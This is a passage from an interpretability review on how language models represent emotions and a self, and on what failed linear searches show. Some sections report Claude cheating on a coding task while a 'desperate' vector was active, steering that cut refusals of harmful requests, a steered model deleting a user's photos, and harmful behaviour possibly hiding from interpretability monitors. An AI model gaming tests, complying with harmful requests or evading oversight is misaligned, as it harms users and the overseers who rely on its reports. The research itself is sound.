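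A V shape means that strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to have high arousal. Sun and colleagues saw this tendency when they steered Llama: pushing valence in either direction raised the arousal of the text. Hollowell found only a partial V shape in Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of 0.24 between the size of an emotion's valence and its position on the second component.

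A linear readout that used only the valence axis could miss this relation, much as the linear probes in Othello-GPT missed the colour of the discs. But in the models studied so far, a second direction encodes much of the missing information.

### What the searches could still miss

The measured curvature is too slight to hide emotion in general from linear methods. The choice of stories, layers and word lists has caused more of the known misses, and arousal is the clearest case. Researchers have tested some other aspects of emotion much less.

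If Olah's rule that intensity is represented by scaling holds for emotions, the vector for terror should point in the same direction as the vector for fear but be longer. In Gemma 2 27B, "afraid" and "terrified" have a cosine similarity of 0.933, an angle of about 21°, compared with 9° between "afraid" and "scared". This suggests that the model represents terror largely as stronger fear. But subtracting the average over all emotions also changes the angles, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the rule.

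The vectors' lengths don't show whether the model represents an emotion's intensity either. Hollowell found that length correlates with valence at 0.41 but not significantly with arousal, and doesn't interpret length as intensity. The Tylenol example shows that one vector can respond to the seriousness of a situation. A fuller test would need texts in which the same emotion varies from mild to extreme, because averaging over stories removes that variation.

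Sun and colleagues, like Choi and Weber, used only comments with a single emotion label, which removes mixed feelings from the data. Choi and Weber also built their maps only from comments the model labelled correctly, which for Gemma 2 9B was about 19% of them. The comments it got wrong lay closer to the boundary between the labelled emotion and the one the model named. Some of these may have been real mixtures of emotions rather than mistakes.

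If emotional blends follow Olah's rule of composition as addition, a bittersweet text should contain some of the happiness vector and some of the sadness vector. The two would partly cancel on the valence axis, so the text could look neutral. Separate vectors for the two emotions might reveal more, but they point in partly opposite directions and could cancel too. Hollowell proposes adding pairs of emotion vectors to a model to see whether it writes emotionally blended or incoherent text.

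Claude's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase and the text about to follow, whereas a person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that represents a character's emotion at every token, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish 15 emotions in specially written dialogues. On held-out examples, it was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But the classifier's directions were barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated them most had little recognisable emotion.

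The second observation is a weaker reason to reject the classifier than the low activation on ordinary text. Hollowell found that most of the top passages for the ordinary "desperate" and "surprised" vectors in Gemma also contained no relevant emotion, and one was from a patent for a combustion engine. Over half of the 171 vectors activated most strongly on a number, punctuation mark, space or function word.

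Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model probably represents it either nonlinearly or in its keys and values, the vectors attention heads use to look up information from earlier tokens. In the second case, the emotion could still be represented linearly. The model computes keys and values from the activation vectors at earlier tokens, so the emotion could lie along a straight direction in those vectors and be absent from the current token until an attention head retrieves it. A search at the current token would then miss it. The lasting state may also not exist.

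**States without an emotion word.** All the searches began with labels chosen by people. A state that occurs only in language models, or that cuts across several human emotions, would have no stories written about it and would appear at best as a mixture of existing vectors. While looking for lasting emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues came across a representation of "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. English has no everyday word for this, and it wasn't on their list of 171 emotions. A search without labels, such as clustering sparse autoencoder atoms, could find other such states, but someone would still have to work out what they were.

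### A concept of fear and a state that works like fear

A model that predicts stories needs a concept of fear, because frightened characters behave differently from calm ones. But it can have this concept without being in a state of fear, just as a reader can understand a ghost story without being afraid. A state that functions as fear would have to arise from the model's own situation and change its behavior in the ways that fear changes people's. Neither evidence of the concept nor evidence of such a state would show whether the model feels anything.

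There is strong evidence for emotion concepts in several families of models, but the evidence for states that function as emotions comes mainly from Claude. In a transcript of the coding task, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active once the cheating solution passed. Steering against the vector also reduced cheating, so some of its activity without steering probably contributes to the behaviour. The size of that contribution is uncertain, because subtracting a vector can push a model towards the opposite emotion as well as remove the original one.

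On one sceptical reading, steering makes the model play a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and the researchers regard the assistant as a character that the model writes. They reply that the character's choices are the model's behaviour, so the distinction may not matter for predicting it. This seems right about behaviour, but it leaves the claim about internal states weaker than the word "emotion" suggests.

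Sun and colleagues suggest that steering works partly by directly changing the probability of individual words. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate on one set of requests from 20% to 86%, and raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. "Sorry" and "can't", which often begin a refusal, lie in a different part of the valence-arousal plane from "sure", so moving along an axis changes how likely each word is. This could explain much of the change in refusals without any change in a state resembling emotion. It explains the cheating less well, because steering towards "desperate" increased cheating without leaving visible signs of emotion in the model's text.

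Tests in smaller models also show that information a probe can read easily may contribute little to a model's output. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed eight emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A linear probe given only a tweet's scores on these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy, respectively. They then removed the subspace spanned by the eight directions and compared the effect with that of equally large changes in random subspaces. Removing the emotion subspace reduced the models' own accuracy on tweets by 2.4 percentage points more than the random changes did in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews the difference was about 0.6 points in both models, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The models apparently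 have other ways to judge sentiment, and the eight directions contribute only a little.

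## Searches for a representation of the self

An emotion vector doesn't show whose emotion it represents. To find a representation of the model itself, researchers mostly reuse the difference-in-means method. They contrast texts by or about the model with texts by or about someone else, then test the resulting vector by steering. Their results depend heavily on who that someone else is.

### The Assistant among other characters

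AI companies train a chat model to write as one particular character, usually called the Assistant. In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared this character with 275 others, from consultants to ghosts, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the model gave 1,200 answers to a fixed set of questions, and another model removed the answers that didn't express the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activation vectors over each role's answers and defined

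Assistant Axis = average(default Assistant) − average(all roles).

The largest principal component of the role vectors points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards one end, and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default Assistant lies almost at one end of the range on this component, but well inside the range on the other components. The main difference among the characters is therefore roughly how much they resemble the Assistant.

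Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to give up their identity as an AI. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen without steering, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Lu and colleagues also prevented the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training, and it did not lower scores on tests of ability.

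The models use this axis, but that doesn't show that they represent the Assistant as themselves. Steering base models along the same axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, although nobody had trained them to be assistants. In the chat models, a reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the content of the user's latest message, which predicted it with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. The axis seems to measure how much the speaking character resembles a helpful professional, which a model could represent about any character.

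### Recognising its own text

Another approach is to contrast texts the model wrote with texts people wrote. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a small chat model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. In three of four datasets, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human version in 57% to 66% of cases. The base model did so in close to 50% of cases.

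Researchers computed a self-recognition vector from 290 pairs of texts that the chat model had judged correctly. Adding the vector in layers 14 to 16 made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them. The vector also worked when they applied it only to the text's tokens and not to the answer token. Adding it at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated task about recognising names, so it doesn't simply make the model say yes.

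Before steering, Ackerman and Panickssery removed directions that distinguish "yes" from "no" and "I" from "he" or "she". This was a sensible way to separate authorship from the wording of the answer. But if a model has a more general representation of itself that overlaps with its representation of the word "I", this step would have removed part of it.

Authorship judgements also depend on which character the model is playing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write short news summaries as 22 characters, then asked it to judge, as each of those characters and as the Assistant, whether it had written them. As the Assistant, the model claimed the librarian's summaries with an average probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with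 only 0.30.

For the characters least like the Assistant, the best predictor of these claims was

H(Assistant, text) − H(character, text),

where H is the model's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, while it reads the text in the given role. A character tended to claim a text that it found more predictable than the Assistant did. G. tried replacing the Assistant in this formula with each of the other characters. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best of 23 options.

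G. suggests that the model in effect compares the hypothesis that its current character wrote the text with the hypothesis that the Assistant did. The evidence is correlational, and G. hasn't traced a circuit that makes the comparison. If the idea is right, the model doesn't need a stored description of itself to recognise its writing, and the self-recognition vector may carry the result of the comparison rather than a concept of self.

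Models also respond differently to their own text even when nobody asks them about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models answers that all five had written to the same questions. Each model was least uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

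To see how a model represents this uncertainty, G. and Lindsey grouped activation vectors from layer 21 of Llama 3.1 70B by how surprising the latest token was, or by the entropy of the next prediction, and averaged each group. The averages lay along ordered curves, much like those for character counts. When the model read its own replies, the curves lay in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one for another model's replies, even when the conversation format was the same. A probe trained on one kind of text could therefore miss the same quantity in the other.

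Moving activations towards different points on the entropy curve hardly changed the entropy of the output, but the representation of surprise did affect it. When G. and Lindsey asked models directly whether someone else had written part of their reply, the models could often tell, but through a different mechanism from the automatic one. A search based on models' answers about authorship would probably find only the mechanism they use to answer direct questions.

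### Whose pain?

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation that distinguishes harm to the model from harm to others. They wrote 200 sentences, half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and half about other things, such as fear, anger or painless bodily sensations. In each of 25 open models, they computed a difference-in-means vector between the two groups and removed from it the directions along which the second group varied most.

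The choice of comparison group strongly affects how distinct "pain" looks. With this method, the pain direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion. When the researchers instead compared both with neutral sentences, the similarity rose to 0.77. So this method's pain direction excludes much of what pain has in common with other bad states.

They next tested it on 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, rejected or threatened the model; in others, the user described their own suffering; the rest were neutral. The researchers read the activations just before the reply and expressed them in standard deviations from each model's average. Harm to the model scored +0.43, the user's suffering −0.60 and neutral conversations −0.35. Harm to the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models. On the directions for fear and negative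 emotion, the user's suffering scored higher.

Insults differ from grief in more than their target, so content could explain part of this gap. To test this, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote some conversations so that users aimed the same insults at themselves, and the score fell from +0.58 to +0.12. Kind messages addressed to the model scored −0.03, so being addressed as "you" isn't enough to produce a high score.

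To investigate whose pain the axis represents, the researchers swapped the speakers' roles, gave the model other identities, and presented each conversation as lines from a book the user was writing.

| Condition | Harm to the next speaker | Other speaker's suffering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | +0.43 | −0.60 | 1.03 |
| User and assistant swapped | +0.46 | −0.52 | 0.98 |
| Model plays Marie Curie | +0.58 | −0.67 | 1.25 |
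| Model plays a talking teapot | +0.59 | −0.68 | 1.27 |
| Lines from a book | +0.24 | −0.30 | 0.55 |

The gap survives when the user is about to speak and when the next speaker is a teapot. It shrinks when neither character in the conversation is about to reply. Tagliabue and colleagues list five things that the axis might track:

- the state of whoever occupies the reply position in the chat format
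- the state of the person being addressed, who will speak next, whatever the format
- a kind of pain specific to AI systems
- the model's representation of itself
- a pain-like state of the model, as opposed to a representation of one

The results don't show which of these explanations is correct. The swap and the change of characters fit the first two most easily. Threats that make sense only for an AI, such as being shut down, scored slightly lower when the model played a human, an animal or an object, as the third and fourth predict. But the drop was only 0.09 and occurred in 16 of the 25 models, and it isn't clear that the models fully took on the characters.

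Steering had large effects on behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop denying that it has internal states, then offered it two buttons, one that would delete the user's family photos and another that would delete their spam. It never chose to delete the photos without steering, but did so 94% of the time with the pain vector and 19% with random vectors. This isn't good evidence that the model was acting on pain of its own, because steering also made it less likely to press a button that promised relief with no downside (56% compared with 86%). In related tests, the steered model named the harmful button on 52% of prompts both when asked which was better to press and when asked which was worse.

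### Comparing probes with self-reports

A model's answers to questions about itself might seem to settle whose state a probe reads. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested this with four pairs of states, such as happy and sad or bored and interested. After each turn of 40 conversations, a small Llama model rated its state from 0 to 9. Its single most likely answer was nearly always one of a few digits, so Martorell instead used the average weighted by the model's probabilities:

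rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9).

In the March 2026 version of the study, this rating correlated at 0.40 to 0.76 with a linear probe's reading of the model's previous reply. Steering along the probe's direction changed the rating as expected.

A later version covered eight models, and its conclusion was much less favourable. Asking the question changed the probe's reading, and the rating mostly tracked the state after the question rather than before it. In six of the seven models used to study the effect of size, the rating was on average less closely related to the matching probe than to the strongest of the other three probes. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, didn't do better in either respect.

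The ratings were also only weakly specific to the model. Across the four states, a model's rating of itself had an association of 0.31 to 0.44 with its rating of "the assistant" and 0.27 to 0.38 with its rating of the user. The gap would probably be clearer if the model had read its own state and inferred the user's separately. The overall mood of the conversation may influence both answers. Martorell argues that steering shows some causal link between internal states and reports, but that the reports shouldn't be used as measurements unless researchers show that they track the state the model was in before the question was asked.

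### The binding problem

Even a model with good representations of "self" and "happy" needs a way to connect them. Let s, o, h and d be the vectors for self, other, happy and sad. If the network simply adds up everything in a sentence, "I am happy, you are sad" gives

s + h + o + d,

and "I am sad, you are happy" gives

s + d + o + h.

These are the same vector, so no probe, however flexible, can tell the sentences apart. Models do represent who feels what, so they must use more than a plain sum. This is an example of the binding problem. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, review possible solutions and how each would affect a search for features. They call their arguments conjectural because many concern idealised networks.

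One option is to use different directions for different roles. The network could transform the speaker's features with one fixed matrix, A, and the other person's with another, B. The two sentences then give

Ah + Bd and Ad + Bh,

which differ. In a large space, A and B can send "happy" in almost perpendicular directions, so a linear probe can read each person's mood. A sparse autoencoder would probably find two atoms for "happy", which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Nothing in the dictionary would show that the atoms represent the same emotion in different people. Echoes are also another reason why reading and steering can need different directions, since a probe can pick up both echoes while the network relies mainly on one.

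Suppose one coordinate represents the speaker's mood and another represents the other person's, with happy as 1 and sad as −1. This code is entirely linear, but a badly chosen contrast can still miss it.

| Text | Speaker's mood | Other person's mood |
|---|---|---|
| I am happy | 1 | 0 |
| I am sad | −1 | 0 |
| You are happy | 0 | 1 |
| You are sad | 0 | −1 |

The two "I" texts average to (0, 0), and so do the two "you" texts, so the difference-in-means vector for "self" is zero. The vector for "happy" is (1, 1), and projecting either "I am happy, you are sad" or its reverse onto it gives zero. Only a contrast that changes the person but not the emotion, such as "I am happy" minus "you are happy", shows that the network distinguishes the two people.

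A second option is to multiply vectors using the outer product, a table containing every entry of one vector times every entry of the other, so that each combination of features gets its own pattern. Since an activation vector is too small to hold the whole table, the network would have to compress it. With only two fixed roles, this is equivalent to using role-specific directions. But if any feature can combine with any other, 1,000 features produce a million possible combinations. Most would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to learn, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such undetected features "dark matter". They found mixed evidence that real networks use such codes.

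The third option is to leave the information at separate tokens and link those tokens. A token could carry a pointer to the position of another token, or two tokens could carry matching labels, like the shared ID numbers that connect records in a database. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence for both in language models. The labels only have to match within one text, so they could be different in every text. Averaging over many texts would then cancel them out, and examining one token at a time couldn't reveal the match. If a model linked an emotion to itself in this way, there might be an ordinary direction for the emotion but no direction for its link to the self.

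### Separate emotion vectors for two speakers

The Anthropic study of emotion concepts addresses part of this concern with linear methods. Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion independently. This let them compute four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of who had the emotion (the human or the assistant) and whose turn it was.

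The vectors for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn closely resembled those for the human's emotion during the human's turn. The two sets of vectors for whoever wasn't speaking also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore has one set of emotion directions for the current speaker and another for the other speaker, regardless of which one is the assistant. The similarities between emotions follow much the same pattern in both sets, as one would expect if they were echo features.

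The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they found no significant set of emotion directions used only for the Assistant. The "other speaker" vectors also seem to partly represent how the current speaker might react, so the two roles aren't completely separate.

For people whom a text only mentions, the model seems to retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues used texts that gave two people different emotions and then referred to each of them again. At each repeat mention, the vector for that person's emotion became more active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This fits the third option, in which the information stays at earlier tokens until the model retrieves it.

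These results show that a linear method can recover who feels what if the labels include the speaker. But the present speaker isn't always the model, because during the user's turn it is the user. The pain axis has the same problem, because it responds much as it would if it tracked whoever speaks next.

### Null results about the self

Nobody has demonstrated a nonlinear representation of the self in a language model. The curves for surprise and entropy come closest, because they occupy different subspaces for the model's own text and for other text. But they represent how predictable the text is, and averages and principal components were enough to find them. Lu and colleagues think a linear direction probably doesn't capture the Assistant, and add that the model's weights may store parts of the character that don't appear in its activations. Their caution is reasonable, but it isn't evidence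 that the representation is nonlinear.

Among negative results, the binding problem most weakens the evidence from failing to find one general "self" direction. A model could distinguish its own states from other people's without such a direction. Even if the model encodes this distinction linearly, averaging over different emotions can hide it.

The absence of emotion directions specific to the Assistant is harder to dismiss. The Assistant's and the human's emotion vectors were very similar when each was speaking, so a separate linear set for the Assistant is unlikely. The model could still link emotions to the Assistant through matching labels or through attention to earlier tokens. The pain axis also barely changes with the character, but this is weaker evidence against a self-representation. The models may not have taken on the characters, and every reading came from the position just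 before the next speaker's reply.

The weak relation between ratings and probes could be partly due to the probes' limitations. If a model represented its own mood and the user's along different directions, a probe that mixed the two would poorly match even an accurate self-report. But the probes' limitations can't explain why the model's ratings of itself and of the user are so closely related, since that comparison uses only the model's answers.

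The shape of the representation also matters little for the base models' failure to recognise their own text. They may have been bad at following the instruction to judge authorship. However, the entropy comparison involves no such instruction, and the base version of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, showed no difference in entropy between its own text and other models' text.

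## What a failed linear search shows

A linear search can fall short because of the shape of the representation, the labels, or the way researchers summarise the results. The table compares six cases. In the last column, "information" means that the search failed to recover the property, and "structure" means that it recovered the property's values but did not show how the network arranges them.

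| Case | Form of the code | What a linear probe reads | What single atoms show | What revealed the rest | What the search missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B | Circle in a plane | Each day, but not the order of the days | One day or a few neighbouring days | Clustering atoms and plotting them together | Structure |
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Curve in six dimensions | The count, with an R² of 0.985 | A range of counts | Averaging the activation vectors for each count | Structure |
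| Mean of a list of numbers in Llama 3.2 1B | Curved surface | Differences between nearby means | Not part of the study | Fitting a curve through the averages | Structure |
| Token sequences in small GRUs | Size of each token's vector | 1% of whole sequences | Probably which tokens occur, but not their order | Decoding one token at a time | Information |
| Discs in Othello-GPT | Straight direction for "mine" or "yours" | Very little about black or white | Not part of the study | Changing the labels | Information |
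| Arousal in Llama 3.1 8B | Straight direction that no single principal component matches | Arousal, if fitted to ratings | Not part of the study | Combining several components | Information |

The shape of the representation hid information from linear searches only in the recurrent networks. Othello-GPT and Llama 3.1 8B had linear directions for the missing property, but the searches overlooked them for other reasons. Assuming linearity is therefore one of several ways a search can go wrong, and in language models it has so far caused searches to miss the structure of a representation more often than the information in it.

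Researchers eventually found the representation in all six cases, but Lee and colleagues also list a case that remains open. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer relations, such as a company and its chief executive. The models may not represent the rarer relations, or may represent them in some other form. The failure is stronger evidence against a representation if the method was likely to find one that existed.

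### Updating on a null result

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the representation exists. Let d be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, which is the probability that the method reports a representation when there is none. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives

P(present | null) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The null lowers the probability by

p(1 − p)(d − f) / P(null),

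where P(null) is the denominator of the first formula. A null therefore counts against a representation roughly in proportion to the detection rate, less the false alarm rate. If the two rates are equal, the search tells us nothing.

The detection rate d is an average over the forms the representation might take, weighted by how probable each form is. Someone who assumes that all representations are straight directions uses only the rate for straight directions. This inflates d, because linear methods are best at finding straight directions, and makes a null result look like stronger evidence that the representation is absent than it is.

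Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose p is 50%, the false alarm rate is 5%, and the method detects 90% of directional codes but only 20% of others. If we give other codes a weight of 30%, the average detection rate is

d = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

After a null result, the probability is then 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.95), or about 25%. If we assume that all codes are directional, d is 0.9 and the probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%.

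The next table varies the weight and adds a second linear search. It assumes that the two searches fail independently for a given form of code.

| Weight on other codes | Average detection rate | Probability after one null | Probability after two nulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 83% | 15% | 7% |
| 30% | 69% | 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 55% | 32% | 26% |

Repeating a linear search makes the bias worse. After two null results, someone who assumes that representations are linear directions would almost rule out the representation, while someone who gives 30% weight to other codes would still put its probability at about one in six. With that weight, the first null result lowers the probability of a directional representation from 35% to about 6%, but raises the probability of one in another form from 15% to 19%. A second linear search therefore mostly retests for directional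 codes, which the first had already made unlikely.

The 20% detection rate is too low for circles and curves, since linear probes recover weekdays and character counts well, and too high for the small GRUs, where a linear probe recovered almost nothing. The 90% rate for straight directions may also be too high. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, points out that a failed search for a feature can be due to the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoder. An inactive atom doesn't show that the information is absent either, because a more specialised atom may carry it.

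The survey reports an experiment with 128 planted features, which let researchers compare the autoencoder's dictionary with the one that generated the data. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active atoms, but only 23.4% with 50. Another method recovered every feature when it covered the right range of feature frequencies, but only 3.9% when it didn't. Although the data were synthetic, the results show that settings alone can greatly change a detection rate. If the rate for directional codes in our example were 60% instead of 90%, a null result would leave 35%.

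### Reading through weighted sums

There are good reasons to give nonlinear codes much less than 30%. One comes from how a transformer layer works. Each neuron computes

g(w · x + b),

where x is the normalised activation vector, w and b are fixed weights, and g is a simple nonlinear function. Attention heads also form their queries, keys and values from weighted sums. If replacing x with x′ changes anything that the layer computes, then w · x must differ from w · x′ for at least one set of weights w. Anything the layer uses must therefore affect some linear projection. A representation that left every projection unchanged would be useless to it.

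This argument is sound, but a concept can affect projections without having a direction of its own. Consider again the circle of weekdays with radius 1, with all texts that don't mention a weekday at its centre. No linear probe can separate the two groups. But a layer can do it with seven neurons, one for each day, that compute

ReLU(uₖ · x − 0.8),

where uₖ points at day k. On Tuesday, the Tuesday neuron gives 0.2 and the others give zero, because the neighbouring days score only 0.62 along Tuesday's direction. At the centre, all seven give zero. The sum of the neurons is therefore 0.2 for any weekday and zero otherwise. Each neuron reads one direction, and together they detect a property that has none.

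If the layer writes this sum into its output, "mentions a weekday" becomes a linear direction one layer later. Something like this happens at the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking calculation. This is a strong reason to search every layer before reporting a null result. But searching every layer helps only if the network computes the concept as a single quantity, and a network could use the seven day neurons separately without ever adding them up.

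The onion code shows another gap in the argument. In the two-token example, changing the second token moves the state along a straight line, so a later layer can respond to it. But the first token moves the state ten times as far along the same line, so no linear readout recovers the second token well.

Lee and colleagues note that the main proofs that training favours linear representations apply only to the last layer. There, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the activation vector and that token's vector, so the readout is linear by design. Most searches for emotions and a self take place in the intermediate layers, so the proofs offer limited help in interpreting a failed search.

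### The record of linear methods

The other main argument is that linear methods keep working. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, an essay by a researcher who posts as beren, collects examples. Small linear edits to a model's weights can change a stored fact, deleting a subspace can remove a concept, and averaging the weights of related models often produces a working model. In the comments, beren guesses that networks are about 90% linear in how they represent features, but calls this number completely uncalibrated.

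A commenter there offers an explanation. In superposition, each reading of a feature contains some interference from the others. Suppose the true value is a and the interference is e. A linear reading returns a + e, so the error is e whatever the value of a. A quadratic reading returns

(a + e)² = a² + 2ae + e²,

and the error now grows with a. Linear codes should therefore be more robust in a crowded space.

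This is a plausible argument against onion codes in large models. In the two-token example, interference of about 0.1 would be enough to corrupt the second token. The argument is weaker against circles and curves. Interference moves a point on the weekday circle by e, just as on a line, and the extra dimensions of the character-count curve seem to keep neighbouring counts apart.

As beren acknowledges, the record of successes is also subject to selection bias. If researchers can only recognise linear features, they will miss any others. The essay adds that training a model against interpretability tools could push harmful behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools can't detect. Past successes would then be a poor guide to how much the model relies on such representations.

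A successful linear probe is also weaker evidence for a linear code than it seems. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) encoded two numbers as 256 using random cosine waves and fed the result to a small network. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe could recover the two numbers almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained. With enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will fit nearly any smooth target.

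To tell the cases apart, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the probe and measured how much of the variance in the activations the two numbers could predict. With 1,024 hidden units, they could predict about 20% in the untrained network, 78% after ordinary training and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights. The linear probe was perfect on both trained networks, so a probe can succeed even when the property occupies only a small part of an otherwise curved representation. The reverse test can also mislead, because a property represented faithfully along a curve also scores low.

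This finding makes a successful probe weaker evidence of a linear code, but it makes a null result somewhat more informative. If wide layers make most smooth properties linearly readable whatever the shape of the code, a fitted probe should miss fewer of them than we would expect from picturing a circle. The higher oscillations in the weekday representation also reduce the number missed. For a property that varies smoothly with the input, and with plenty of labelled data, a detection rate of 20% is probably too low. Null results from difference-in-means vectors and single atoms gain less, because finding them doesn't involve a search for the best weighted sum.

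Some direct comparisons also support using linear probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested whether models that read a description of someone turning around represent the direction the person faces. Direction is circular, so this is a fair place to look for a difference between linear and nonlinear probes. The paper reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate in preliminary experiments but led to the same conclusions.

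### Neurons with one main job

Two sets of findings from late 2026 strengthen the defence. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many researchers had for years been largely wrong to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The paper treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

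*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of individual neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

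Anthropic published similar findings that month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the activation vector as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated concepts, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

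These results make it less likely that networks often store important concepts in forms that no simple unit could express. If they did, we would expect more neurons that we can't describe. The results also give researchers a list of interpretable units to search without choosing labels in advance.

But even when each neuron has a single function, a concept can be spread across several neurons. Each of the seven weekday neurons above has a clear function, but a list of their descriptions would still omit the circle. The curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 are a real example. Cammarata describes something similar as networks grow, with many neurons for particular kinds of car replacing one neuron for cars. Shone and Dunlap found that getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

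The number of neurons involved is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply doesn't test whether 90% of poles have one job, but it does show how much could depend on combinations of neurons even if every neuron were easy to describe.

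In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how well neurons detect harmful text, a property chosen in advance. They selected the neurons without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. On this evidence, searching through neurons is a useful addition to a probe but not a more sensitive replacement for one.

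On balance, the defence justifies giving less weight to codes whose information no linear method can find, perhaps 10% instead of 30% for an ordinary concept in a transformer. The probability after a null result would then be 15% instead of 25%. The 10% weight is a judgement, and nobody has measured it. It should probably be higher for properties that depend on order or on who is speaking, because those are harder to express as a sum of independent features.

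### Planting representations to find

Instead of arguing about the detection rate, researchers can measure it with positive controls, which are representations they have planted and know to be there. To imitate the weekday example, they could take real activation vectors from the layer they want to search and mark half the texts as positive. To each positive text they would add

r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v),

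with a random angle θ, and leave the rest unchanged. They would then run exactly the search that had produced the null. A difference-in-means vector would usually miss this circle, whatever its radius. Other plants could use straight directions, open curves or several items at different magnitudes. If a search finds all of 30 plants of one kind, its detection rate for that kind is at least 90%, with 95% confidence.

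The signal's strength r matters as much as its shape, because a weak linear direction may be harder to find than a large circle. A planted signal tests only methods that read activations, since the model has never learned to use it. Testing methods that intervene on activations requires a network trained to rely on a known encoding.

Csordás and colleagues confirmed that their search could find linear subspaces in 64-unit GRUs that use them. Bhalla and colleagues did a similar check for nonlinear structure by testing sparse autoencoders on synthetic manifolds, which makes their finding of dilution in Llama more credible.

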